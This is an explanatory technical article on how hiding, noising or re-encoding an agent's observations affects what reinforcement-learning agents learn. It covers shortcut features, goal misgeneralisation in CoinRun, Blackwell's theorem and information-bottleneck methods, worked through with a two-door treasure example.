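# How restricting or scrambling observations shapes what learning agents learn

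## Observations, states and task structure

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Other agents learn by copying a demonstrator, or start from a language model that has learned from text. Almost none of them observes everything about its situation. A robot has a camera image, a game-playing program has the pixels of one screen, and a language model has a passage of text. Researchers can cut these inputs down, add noise to them, reorder them or rename their parts, which often affects both what the agent learns and how well it performs. Some agents fail under such changes, while others learn behaviour that transfers better to new tasks. Explaining the difference requires a few terms, many of which predate deep learning.

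### States and observations

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward. A state describes the situation completely enough that, once the current state and action are known, earlier states do not change the probability of what comes next. This is the Markov property.

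A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either one action or a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to the end, such as a single game or, in an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a single conversation with a chatbot. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86.

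In an MDP, the agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows what state it is in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s), the probability that the agent receives observation o when the state is s. Kaelbling and colleagues let this probability depend on the last action too. This changes little, because the state can include the last action. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state.

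An environment is partially observable when the current observation does not determine the state. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, each of which may call for a different action. A robot that reacts only to its latest image must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Some randomness in the policy helps a little, because the robot then sometimes does the right thing in each place. Memory helps more, ideally in the form of a belief state, which is a probability distribution over states given all observations and actions so far.

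### Two doors

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small POMDP in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or take a small penalty to listen, which correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. A simpler related problem, with no tiger and no listening, can show how two agents that look alike in training may have learned different things.

A treasure lies behind the left or the right door with equal probability. The agent opens one door and the episode ends, with a reward of 1 for the treasure and 0 otherwise. A lamp in the room points to the correct door 90% of the time. The wall has either stripes or dots. In every training level, it has stripes when the treasure is on the left and dots when it is on the right. In all other levels, the pattern is random.

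The state here is the side the treasure is on, and the observation is the lamp direction and wall pattern together. For the lamp, O(points left | treasure left) = 0.9 in every level. For the wall, O(stripes | treasure left) = 1 in training and 0.5 elsewhere.

Suppose one agent has learned to open the door the lamp points to, and another has learned to open the left door when the walls are striped and the right door when they are dotted. Over twenty training levels, the lamp-follower should find about 18 treasures and the wall-follower will find all 20. Someone comparing these scores would probably conclude that both had learned the task and that the wall-follower had learned it slightly better. In levels with random wall patterns, the lamp-follower still succeeds 90% of the time, while the wall-follower drops to chance, or 50%.

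### Task structure and surface features

Task structure means the features of a task that decide which actions succeed: its dynamics, its goal, and which differences between situations matter. In the two-door task, it includes the facts that one door hides a treasure, that opening a door ends the episode, and that the lamp is steadily connected with the treasure. The rest of the observation, such as the wall pattern or the colour of the doors, is surface. The wall pattern is also a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts success in training but not in the conditions where the agent is later used. An agent cannot tell from the image alone that the lamp is structure and the wall pattern is surface, because both go along with reward and the difference between them appears only when the level changes.

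Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, build this division into the observation function. Their levels share one underlying MDP and differ only in a parameter θ, and in level θ the agent receives

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function f is the same in every level, g_θ varies between levels, and h combines their outputs into one observation. In the two-door task, f would produce the lamp (if its direction counts as part of the state) and g_θ would produce the wall.

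They found a shortcut of this kind in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earned reward for moving forward through 47 training levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the agent makes progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains were two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

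A linear example from the same paper shows why a policy with good training scores may still rely on a shortcut. The task is a linear quadratic regulator, a control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The observation stacks two transformed copies of the state s, W_c s and W_θ s, either of which is enough to recover the state. W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each level. Let P be the best linear rule for acting on the state directly. In a single training level, a policy can take a share α of its action from W_c s and the remaining 1 − α from W_θ s and output exactly Ps for any α, so infinitely many policies tie for best. In a new level, only the policy with α = 1 still outputs Ps. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues show that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on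 W_θ.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the misleading feature is the better predictor during training. One of their examples of such a conflict is a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The wall pattern also creates a structural conflict, because it is right every time in training and the lamp is not, so a learner that maximises training reward ought to follow the wall. The task would be underspecified if the wall matched the treasure in only 90% of training levels, with errors independent of the lamp's. Following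 the lamp and following the wall would then each succeed 90% of the time, and no rule that combined them would do better, because when they disagreed each would be equally likely to be right. Something other than reward would have to determine which one the agent followed. In the systems D'Amour and colleagues tested, changing the random seed was enough to change how a model behaved outside its training distribution.

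### New levels and changed distributions

Describing performance on unseen tasks requires a model of a whole collection of tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual MDP, in which a context c, such as the random seed of a game level, stays constant within an episode and determines everything about that level except the available actions. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, with no further learning in between.

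Test contexts can be new but come from the same source as the training contexts. In the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and is then tested on the full range of levels that the same generator can produce. The source can also change, as when engineers train a robot's policy in simulation and then run it on the physical machine. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) writes the change as a pair of distributions, p_train(c) and p_eval(c), and lets the observation function depend on the context as well as the state. The wall pattern requires this dependence on context, since the treasure and the doors stay the same and only the link between treasure and wall differs.

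The usual measure of generalisation is the generalisation gap, the expected return on training tasks minus the expected return on unseen ones.

| Policy | Training levels | New levels, same generator | Levels with random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the wall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The wall-follower has a gap of zero and the best score of the three on new levels from the training generator. Its weakness appears only when the distribution changes. The coin-tosser has a gap of zero everywhere but is useless, which is why Kirk and colleagues advise using the gap alongside test performance.

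Whether more training levels would help also depends on why the wall matched. If the pattern was random in training too and matched in all ten levels by luck (a chance of 1 in 1,024), more levels from the same generator would soon include mismatches. More levels would not help if the generator always makes the wall match.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent dodged enemies and obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its goal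 does not.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so scores need careful interpretation. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

More varied training helps, though how much variety an agent needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement in CoinRun when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese within a region of the upper right corner. But this agent kept relying on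 location until that region was quite large.

### Finding out what an agent has learned

A neural network passes an observation through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, called a representation of the observation. To find out what a representation contains, researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to predict a variable of interest from it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a way of estimating the mutual information between the representation and the variable, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

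A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. A probe can recover a good deal even from the features of a network with random weights, and a flexible probe may memorise its training data. One control, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract that score from the real one. This control does not solve a harder problem, which is that a probe can recover information the network does not use. For example, a probe might read the lamp's direction from the wall-follower's network with near-perfect accuracy because the lamp was in the image and the network happened to keep its direction, even though that direction has no effect on which door the agent opens. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered properties that were useless for the network's task.

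Researchers can intervene on an agent's representation to test whether the agent uses the information in it. They edit the representation, for example by changing the numbers that encode "lamp left" to those that encode "lamp right", and check whether the agent now opens the other door. If the edit changed nothing else and the agent switches doors, it was using the information.

One can also test what an agent has learned by changing the task, without looking inside the network. D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests. Some measure average performance on a shifted distribution, as in the last column of the table above. Others compare matched cases that differ in one respect. For the two-door agents, the obvious comparison keeps the lamp as it is and swaps the wall. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in another maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal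 line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded colour and shape together, so neither choice was a mistake by the training objective, but the agent's behaviour depended far more on colour.

Tests of this kind can distinguish only between explanations that the tester thought to compare. The CoinRun agent's run to the end of the level fits both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end" equally well. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to decide between the two, and the results favoured "move right".

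## Hiding information and re-encoding it

Covering the scoreboard in *Sonic* with a black rectangle hides a feature from the agent, while randomising the pattern on the wall leaves the feature visible but breaks its link with the treasure. Other changes, such as mirroring the screen or printing the score in Roman numerals, hide nothing. Whether such a change helps or harms an agent depends on the properties of the change and on how the agent learns.

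### Four questions about an alteration

Changes to an agent's observations differ most basically in whether they lose information. Garbling an observation means passing it through a noisy or lossy channel that does not depend on the hidden state. Examples include adding static to a camera image and always covering the same corner with a black rectangle. Re-encoding an observation means changing its form by a reversible rule, such as mirroring an image, so that anyone who knows the rule can recover the original.

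An agent can learn a fixed change to its observations as though it were part of the task. If the change varies from episode to episode, the agent has to work out the current version each time or find a policy that does not depend on it. Agents that receive shuffled inputs have this problem whenever the order changes.

Researchers can alter an agent's observations during training, during use, or both. An agent that trains on mirrored screens can learn to play on them, but one that sees them only after training has to rely on the policy it learned on normal screens.

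When an agent learns from a teacher, it also matters whose observations the designer has altered. A teacher that sees more than the learner acts on information the learner lacks. The learner may then base its actions on a feature that merely accompanies the teacher's actions, an error called causal confusion.

### The lamp under different alterations

The two-door task shows how much the answers matter. Suppose the lamp now shines blue for left and orange for right instead of pointing at a door, and is still correct 90% of the time. The wall is blank for now. An agent that has learned what the colours mean succeeds in 90% of episodes.

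Now a loose wire reverses the colour in a random 20% of episodes. The agent opens the correct door if the original colour was right and the wire did not reverse it, or if the original colour was wrong and the wire reversed it. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. No other rule does better, because the same door is still more likely to be correct for each colour.

Suppose instead that someone permanently swaps the colours, so that orange means left and blue means right. The lamp is as informative as before, and an agent that trains with the new colours gets back to 90%, but one that keeps the rule it learned from the old colours succeeds only 10% of the time.

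The swap becomes much more damaging if a coin toss at the start of each episode determines whether it happens. Blue is then equally likely whichever door hides the treasure, so no rule based on the colour can do better than 50%. Within any one episode the colours still follow a reversible rule, but an agent that does not know which rule applies cannot reverse it, so a re-encoding with an unknown key acts as a garbling.

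The agent can decode the signal if it receives the key. Suppose the lamp flashes once at the start of each episode in the colour that means "left" for that episode, goes dark, and then gives its signal. The agent should open the left door if the signal matches the flash, and the right door otherwise. This succeeds 90% of the time, but the agent needs memory because the flash is gone by the time it must choose.

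| Change to the lamp | Best possible success | Success of an agent that keeps the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Colour reversed in a random 20% of episodes | 74% | 74% |
| Colours swapped permanently | 90% | 10% |
| Colours swapped by a coin toss each episode | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-toss swap, with a flash that gives the key | 90% | 50% |

Mutual information follows the same pattern as the middle column. The plain lamp carries 0.53 bits about the side of the treasure, and the lamp with the loose wire carries 0.17. In the case with the flash, neither the flash nor the signal carries any information alone, but together they carry the full 0.53 bits. Determining whether an alteration has lost information therefore requires considering everything the agent receives over an episode, since inspecting one observation at a time can give the wrong answer.

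How often the noise changes also matters. If the lamp lights up three times per episode, with an independent 10% chance of error each time, the majority signal is right 97% of the time. If the wire also has a 20% chance of reversing each signal separately, the majority is right 83% of the time, and more signals would push this towards 100%. If the wire instead has a 20% chance of reversing all the signals in an episode together, the majority is right 78% of the time, and more signals can't raise this above 80%.

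### Blackwell's theorem

None of the changes in the table raises the best possible success rate above 90%. This is an instance of a general result by the statistician David Blackwell about comparing sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states Blackwell's theorem for channels. A channel κ is a table that gives the probability of each signal in each state. A channel κ₁ is a garbling of κ₂ if κ₁ = λκ₂ for some table of probabilities λ, meaning that randomly altering κ₂'s signal can produce κ₁'s signal. By the theorem, κ₁ is a garbling of κ₂ exactly when, in every decision problem, an agent using κ₂ can expect at least as much reward as an agent using κ₁, if each uses the best rule for its channel.

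Half of the proof is short. Suppose one agent sees the clean lamp and another sees the lamp with the loose wire. The agent with the clean lamp can pretend, with probability 0.2, that it saw the other colour. If it then follows the other agent's rule, it will succeed exactly as often. So the clean lamp is at least as useful as the garbled one, and usually more useful, because the agent doesn't have to add this noise. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) gives the argument in one line: if q is a garbling K of p, then any plan α for q becomes the plan α∘K for p.

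The converse, that q is better than p for some task whenever q is not a garbling of p, is harder to prove. One proof considers all the joint distributions of states and actions that an agent could produce using p. This set is convex because agents can randomise between plans. An agent that simply reports q's signal produces a distribution outside the set. A plane therefore separates that distribution from the set, and the plane's coefficients serve as the rewards of a task in which q does better.

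Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved both directions for problems with two possible states, including the two doors, but left the converse open for problems with more states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, then gave a proof that did not require a finite number of outcomes. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, traces later uses of the theorem in areas such as information design and active learning.

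The theorem also distinguishes precisely between garbling and re-encoding. A permanent swap of colours is a table λ that another swap undoes, so each lamp is a garbling of the other and the two are equally valuable. The table for the loose wire also has a matrix inverse, but it contains negative numbers. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no real channel can undo the noise signal by signal.

The argument extends to tasks with many steps. An agent with clean observations can garble each one as it arrives and pass the result to the best policy for the garbled task. Its actions, states and rewards then have the same probabilities as in the garbled task. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses Blackwell's ordering of observation distributions in this way to compare the optimal costs of POMDPs.

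The theorem does not rank sources by how many bits they carry. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states, in one of which no action earns anything. By the probabilities they list, one signal carries 0.66 bits about the state and another 0.31, yet the best expected reward is 0.375 with the first signal and 0.5 with the second. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, and much of the first signal's information is about whether the agent is in the state where its choice makes no difference.

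Changing the state before the sensor reads it also doesn't count as garbling. Rauh and colleagues describe a sensor that always reads one of two states correctly and misreads the other 10% of the time. Exchanging the two states before the sensor reads them raises expected reward from 1.4 to 1.45, because the errors now occur in the state where they do less harm. Moving a noisy camera to a better position is a similar change, and the theorem doesn't imply that it would reduce reward.

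### Why hiding something can still help

Suppose the room again has the wall whose pattern matches the treasure only in training. An agent that learns from reward will follow the pattern, scoring 100% in training and 50% afterwards. If the designer covers the wall, the agent can use only the lamp and scores 90% both in training and afterwards, so removing information raises its score after training by 40 percentage points.

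This is consistent with Blackwell, because covering the wall never improves the best available policy. In training, the best policy scores 100% with the wall visible and 90% with it covered. After training, the best policy scores 90% either way. Covering the wall does improve the policy the learner ends up with, because it removes a shortcut that training would have rewarded.

As Rauh and colleagues state, the theorem requires the decision-maker to know the distribution of the states and the exact distributions that define the channels. The wall-follower does not meet this requirement, because it learned one distribution and works in another. Following the wall was the best policy for the distribution it learned.

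Information can similarly harm an agent that misjudges how reliable the information is. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.8 instead of opening a door. Without a lamp, it would take the 0.8, since guessing is worth only 0.5. Now suppose it has the lamp with the loose wire and believes the lamp is right 90% of the time. It will open a door and earn 0.74 on average. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) reports a more general result, based on work by Whitmeyer. For a broad class of rules for updating beliefs, every rule except Bayes' rule has some decision problem in which a more informative signal lowers the payoff.

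With limited data, an agent can learn to rely on irrelevant details even when the distribution stays the same. A room might have 1,000 of these, such as the position of a vase or the colour of a rug, each of which takes one of two forms at random in every level. Over ten training levels, there is an 86% chance that at least one detail matches the treasure every time, either directly or in reverse, while the lamp has only a 35% chance of a perfect record. Over twenty levels, the chance of a perfect match among the details falls to 0.2%, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that some detail matches at least 18 times, the lamp's average. An agent that doesn't already know the details are random needs more data to learn to ignore them, and hiding them removes that need.

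Even with unlimited data, an agent needs a learning method that finds the best policy. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied agents that use temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each action after each reward. These agents treat their observations as the true state, and most have no memory. Barfuss and Mann replaced the random course of learning with its average, as if each update drew on infinitely many samples, so a shortage of data cannot explain their results.

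Barfuss and Mann found that in a task where a single agent harvests a renewable resource, agents with a partial view could reach better outcomes, and reach them faster, than agents that saw the full state. To get this benefit, they often had to explore more and give less weight to future rewards than agents that saw everything. In some of the environments Barfuss and Mann studied, partial views also did harm, for example by drastically slowing learning or sending it into cycles they call catastrophic.

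They also found that partial observability could help groups of agents overcome social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting against the common interest. Another difference from Blackwell's setting is that his theorem concerns a single decision-maker whose environment does not react to how much it can see. Other agents do react, and an agent may do better if it cannot observe something that would tempt it or the others to behave worse.

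### Observational overfitting

Song and colleagues used the term "observational overfitting" for cases where an agent relies on properties of its observations that are unrelated to the underlying dynamics, as the *Sonic* agent did with the scoreboard. Earlier researchers had found agents that ignored the screen and exploited the fixed course of a deterministic game, and others had tested agents against changing backgrounds. Song and colleagues required the irrelevant part of the observation to be correlated with progress, so that relying on it would help the agent during training.

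They then built artificial tasks in which they controlled how much irrelevant material the agent saw. In the linear control problem from the previous section, the default observation contained 100 useful numbers and 1,000 irrelevant ones that depended on the level. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

A designer who knew which inputs varied by level could solve this artificial problem by penalising the weights attached to those inputs. To see what happens without that knowledge, Song and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and varied only the network. Adding linear layers reduced the gap, even though it did not allow the network to express any new policies. Extra depth or width also helped in several simulated control tasks, but the effect depended on the task and on details of the network.

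Song and colleagues also reversed the usual masking experiment by hiding the useful half of the observation and showing only the part that changed between levels. An agent could then do well only by memorising each training level separately. NatureCNN, the smallest of three image-processing networks at about 600,000 parameters, memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, with 622,000, memorised two but not five. IMPALA-LARGE, with 823,000, could not memorise even two, although more parameters might be expected to make memorising easier. When all three saw the full observation, their ranking on unseen levels was the opposite, with IMPALA-LARGE the best. The researchers attribute the result to IMPALA-LARGE's extra residual blocks, whose connections let signals skip layers. These blocks seem to steer training towards simpler solutions.

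In CoinRun, training scores did not predict how well networks would generalise. Most of the networks tested reached the full 10 points on 100 training levels, but these same networks scored from 3.0 to 6.5 on unseen levels. Formulas based on the size of a network's weights, which researchers had used to predict generalisation in image classification, did not predict it here either.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which a designer added the irrelevant features artificially, often as a separate block of the input. In a real game, decoration and useful objects mix and move around the screen. Later work has still kept the same basic explanation, and *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts Song and colleagues' framework. The CoinRun experiments with a moved coin also showed that a misleading feature can be part of the playing area, in this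 case the end of the level, rather than decoration.

### When the encoding is the obstacle

Re-encoding an observation can greatly change what an agent learns in a fixed number of steps, even though, by Blackwell's theorem, it doesn't change the value of the best policy. For example, an image might encode which side the treasure is on as the parity of a thousand scattered pixels. The image would still contain that information, but a standard network would probably never find it.

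In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) tried to find good encodings automatically. In their system, LIMEN, a language model writes two short programs, one that turns a simulator's state into the agent's observation and one that computes the agent's reward. A reinforcement learning agent trains with both programs, and its success rate is the pair's score. The language model then revises the better programs, and the cycle repeats for 30 candidates. To see which part mattered, they also ran searches that could change only the observation or only the reward.

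Three of the tasks took place on a grid. In the medium-difficulty one, the agent had to pick up a yellow pyramid and put it next to a green square within 80 steps. By default, it saw a 7 × 7 patch of the grid as a flat list of numbers and received a reward of 1 on completion. Changing only the reward gave a success rate of 19%, averaged over ten training runs. Changing both the reward and the observation gave 99%, and so did a search that changed only the observation. In the hard task, which had several rooms and a longer sequence of goals, changing only the reward gave 1% and changing both gave 85%.

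The evolved observation for the medium task is a list of 102 numbers, including the distance and direction from the agent to the pyramid and to the square, the current stage of the task, and the best free cell next to the square. A programmer could compute most of these from the grid in a few lines of code, but the default network apparently could not learn to do so in the four million steps available.

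Jaswal and colleagues conclude that these tasks are limited mainly by observations, because the default view lacks structured information about how objects relate. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the evolved programs give the agent new information as well as a new encoding. They scan the entire grid, so the agent learns where the pyramid is even when it lies outside the default 7 × 7 patch. One could separate the two effects by restricting the evolved program to the 7 × 7 patch, or by giving the agent the whole grid in raw form. The agent has memory and can look around, so the cells outside the patch may not explain much of an 80-point difference, but they could explain some of it.

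The result for the hard task also depended on luck in the search. When Jaswal and colleagues ran the search five times, two runs found observations and rewards that gave success rates of 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%.

A robot arm that had to follow a moving target showed the reverse pattern. Changing only the observation gave 0% success, and changing only the reward gave 70%. The arm's raw readings seem to have contained what it needed, and the original reward was too rare to learn from. Changing both gave only 45%. The evolved observation had 94 numbers, including predicted future positions of the target. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that it was too complicated, and they suggest penalising long observations in future searches. If they are right, the arm would be another case in which a learner did better with a smaller observation.

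### When masking backfires

Hiding a feature harms an agent that needs it, and whether the agent needs it can depend on where the agent will be used. Suppose that after training the wall matches the treasure with probability q. An agent that follows the wall then succeeds with probability q, while an agent whose designer covered the wall succeeds 90% of the time. Covering the wall therefore improves the success rate if q is below 0.9. If the wall still always matches the treasure, covering it lowers the success rate from 100% to 90%.

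A designer who is unsure about q can leave the wall visible and randomise its pattern in some training levels. If the fraction of random levels is r, the wall is right with probability 1 − r/2, which falls below the lamp's 90% once r exceeds 0.2. Following the lamp then earns more reward than following the wall. CoinRun agents needed far fewer random levels to improve, perhaps because the coin, unlike the lamp, was a perfect guide to reward.

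Testing features one by one is a poor way to decide what to hide. In the version of the task with a flash, a designer who checked whether the flash alone predicted the side of the treasure would find no connection, just as with the vase or the rug. But hiding it would cut the best possible success rate from 90% to 50%, because the agent needs the flash to interpret the lamp.

The same can be true of the part of an observation that varies between levels. Song and colleagues note that this part matters in some settings, and that an agent might use it to identify its task and adapt quickly. For example, the colour of a road sign may be irrelevant in one set of driving tasks but the only clue to which country's rules apply in another.

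A mask can also cause problems if it is present only in training. If the wall inputs are all zero while the agent learns, the weights attached to them have no effect on the output, so gradient descent never adjusts them and they keep their random starting values. If the designer then removes the mask, the wall's pattern reaches the rest of the network through these untrained weights and can disturb the agent's choices in ways that training scores would not have revealed. Keeping the mask on after training avoids this.

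## Information bottlenecks inside the agent

An information bottleneck limits or penalises how much information the agent's internal representation carries about the observation. The network therefore tends to keep a feature only if it improves predictions or actions enough to outweigh the penalty. This leaves more of the choice about what to discard to training than masking does, because a designer who masks part of an observation has to decide in advance what the agent can do without.

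### The objective

Let X be the observation, Z the representation that the agent's network computes from it, and Y whatever the representation should help to predict, such as the side the treasure is on. An encoder is a rule, possibly a random one, that turns each observation x into a representation z. The information bottleneck principle, which Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, trace to Tishby and colleagues in 1999, selects the encoder that minimises

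I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the representation carries about the observation, whether relevant to the target or not. The second is the number of bits it carries about the target. One more bit about the observation is worth carrying if it adds more than 1/β bits about the target. When β is small, the best representation carries no information. As β grows, the best representation approaches the smallest one that keeps all the observation's information about the target. Many papers multiply the first term by β instead, so in those papers a large β means strong compression.

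The encoder computes its output Z from the observation X alone, so Z is a garbling of X. By Blackwell's theorem, the best policy based on Z can't outperform the best policy based on X, so a bottleneck can help only by changing which policy the agent learns.

### What the bottleneck keeps

In the two-door task, the lamp is right 90% of the time. Suppose the encoder is deterministic and can keep the lamp's direction, the wall pattern, both or neither. Each cell below gives how many bits the encoder's output carries about the observation, then how many it carries about the treasure.

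| Representation | Wall pattern random | Wall always matches treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Lamp | 1, 0.53 | 1, 0.53 |
| Wall | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both | 2, 0.53 | 1.47, 1 |

When the wall is random, keeping both features costs 2 bits and keeping the lamp costs 1, for the same 0.53 bits about the treasure. The bottleneck drops the wall at any value of β. If β is below 1.88, it drops the lamp too, because 0.53 bits about the treasure no longer justify 1 bit about the observation. (An encoder that adds noise can keep a faint version of the lamp's signal once β exceeds about 1.56.)

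When the wall matches the treasure throughout training, encoding the wall takes 1 bit and provides 1 bit of information about the treasure. The bottleneck therefore favours the wall over the lamp at every β above zero. Encoding the lamp as well would take another 0.47 bits and add no information about the treasure, so the bottleneck keeps the wall and discards the lamp, even though only the lamp will still work later. The bottleneck's objective depends only on the training distribution, so it cannot favour a feature for being reliable elsewhere.

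In a third case, the wall also matches the treasure in 90% of levels, with errors independent of the lamp's. Keeping both features takes 1.68 bits and gives 0.74 bits of information about the treasure. When lamp and wall disagree, the treasure is equally likely to be on either side, whichever feature points left, so an encoder can merge the two kinds of disagreement and keep only three values: both left, both right, or disagreement. This takes 1.50 bits and still gives 0.74 bits about the treasure. The best deterministic encoder uses these three values once β exceeds about 3.3.

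The extra 0.21 bits about the treasure let the agent recognize when it should be unsure, but its success rate stays at 90%. If it could take a sure reward of 0.8 instead of opening a door, the three-valued representation would raise its expected reward from 0.90 to 0.95. How useful a bit about Y is therefore depends on what the agent can do with it, which the bottleneck objective does not measure.

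### A penalty that a network can train on

Nobody can compute these mutual informations exactly for a camera image, so researchers usually replace each with a bound. The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ r), which measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution r and is zero only when the two are the same.

The first term of the objective is the average divergence between the representation of a particular observation and the overall distribution of representations:

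I(X;Z) = E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ p(z))].

Finding p(z) would require averaging over every possible observation. Replacing it with any fixed distribution r(z), usually a standard normal distribution, gives

E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The last term cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is at least I(X;Z). Reducing the left-hand side therefore lowers an upper bound on the information in the representation.

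For the second term, a second network called the decoder estimates the probability q(y | z) of each target. Its average error, E[−log q(y | z)], is at least the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known, so reducing this error raises a floor under I(Z;Y). Dividing the original objective by β and writing w = 1/β, the training loss becomes

E[−log q(y | z)] + w E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))].

In the variational information bottleneck, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the representation, then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the mean. The penalty for each number is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every observation, which makes the representation pure noise.

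The bound can be loose. Suppose an encoder represents "lamp left" by a mean of −1 and "lamp right" by a mean of +1, with σ = 0.5. The representation carries about 0.91 bits, and the penalty is 1.18 bits. If the means move to −2 and +2, the penalty rises to 3.34 bits, although a signal with two possible values can carry at most 1 bit. The penalty therefore depends on the shape of the representation as well as the information in it.

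### Limiting information about the goal

Reinforcement learning supplies rewards instead of labels, so researchers have to decide what the bottleneck should restrict and what it should preserve. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, restricted information about the agent's goal. Their agents received a goal G at the start of each episode, such as the location of a rewarding square, and learned to maximise

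E[r] − β I(A;G | S),

where A is the action and S the state. The penalty counts how many bits the agent's action reveals about its goal, given where it is. It equals the average KL divergence between the agent's policy and a default policy, which averages the agent's behaviour over all possible goals.

In a T-shaped maze with a goal at either end of the crossbar, an agent starting at the bottom should walk up the stem whatever its goal, so its actions there reveal nothing about the goal and incur no penalty. At the junction, it must turn left for one goal and right for the other, which uses 1 bit of information about the goal. Goyal and colleagues call places like this junction decision states. The penalty encourages the agent to learn habits that serve many goals and to depart from them only where the goal matters.

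The agents trained on mazes with two connected rooms and were tested on larger mazes, seeing only a 3 × 3 patch of their surroundings. On mazes with ten small rooms, the agent with the bottleneck learned to solve nearly all of them, while an ordinary goal-directed agent solved fewer than half. The two agents differed in network design as well as objective, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

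Goyal and colleagues also used the penalty to guide exploration. They froze the trained encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for reaching states where the encoder used a lot of goal information, with a smaller bonus for states the agent had already visited often. Such states, like junctions and doorways, are good places to look for new routes. The bottleneck restricted only information about the goal, so it would not have stopped the agent from relying on a misleading wall pattern in its view of the maze.

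### Limiting information about the observation

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, applied the variational penalty to the observation. The target was the agent's action, weighted by how much better it turned out than expected. They argued that compression should help most early in training, when the agent has seen only situations near its starting point. Such limited data often contains chance correlations, as with the vase and the rug in the earlier two-door example, and estimates of future reward are still poor.

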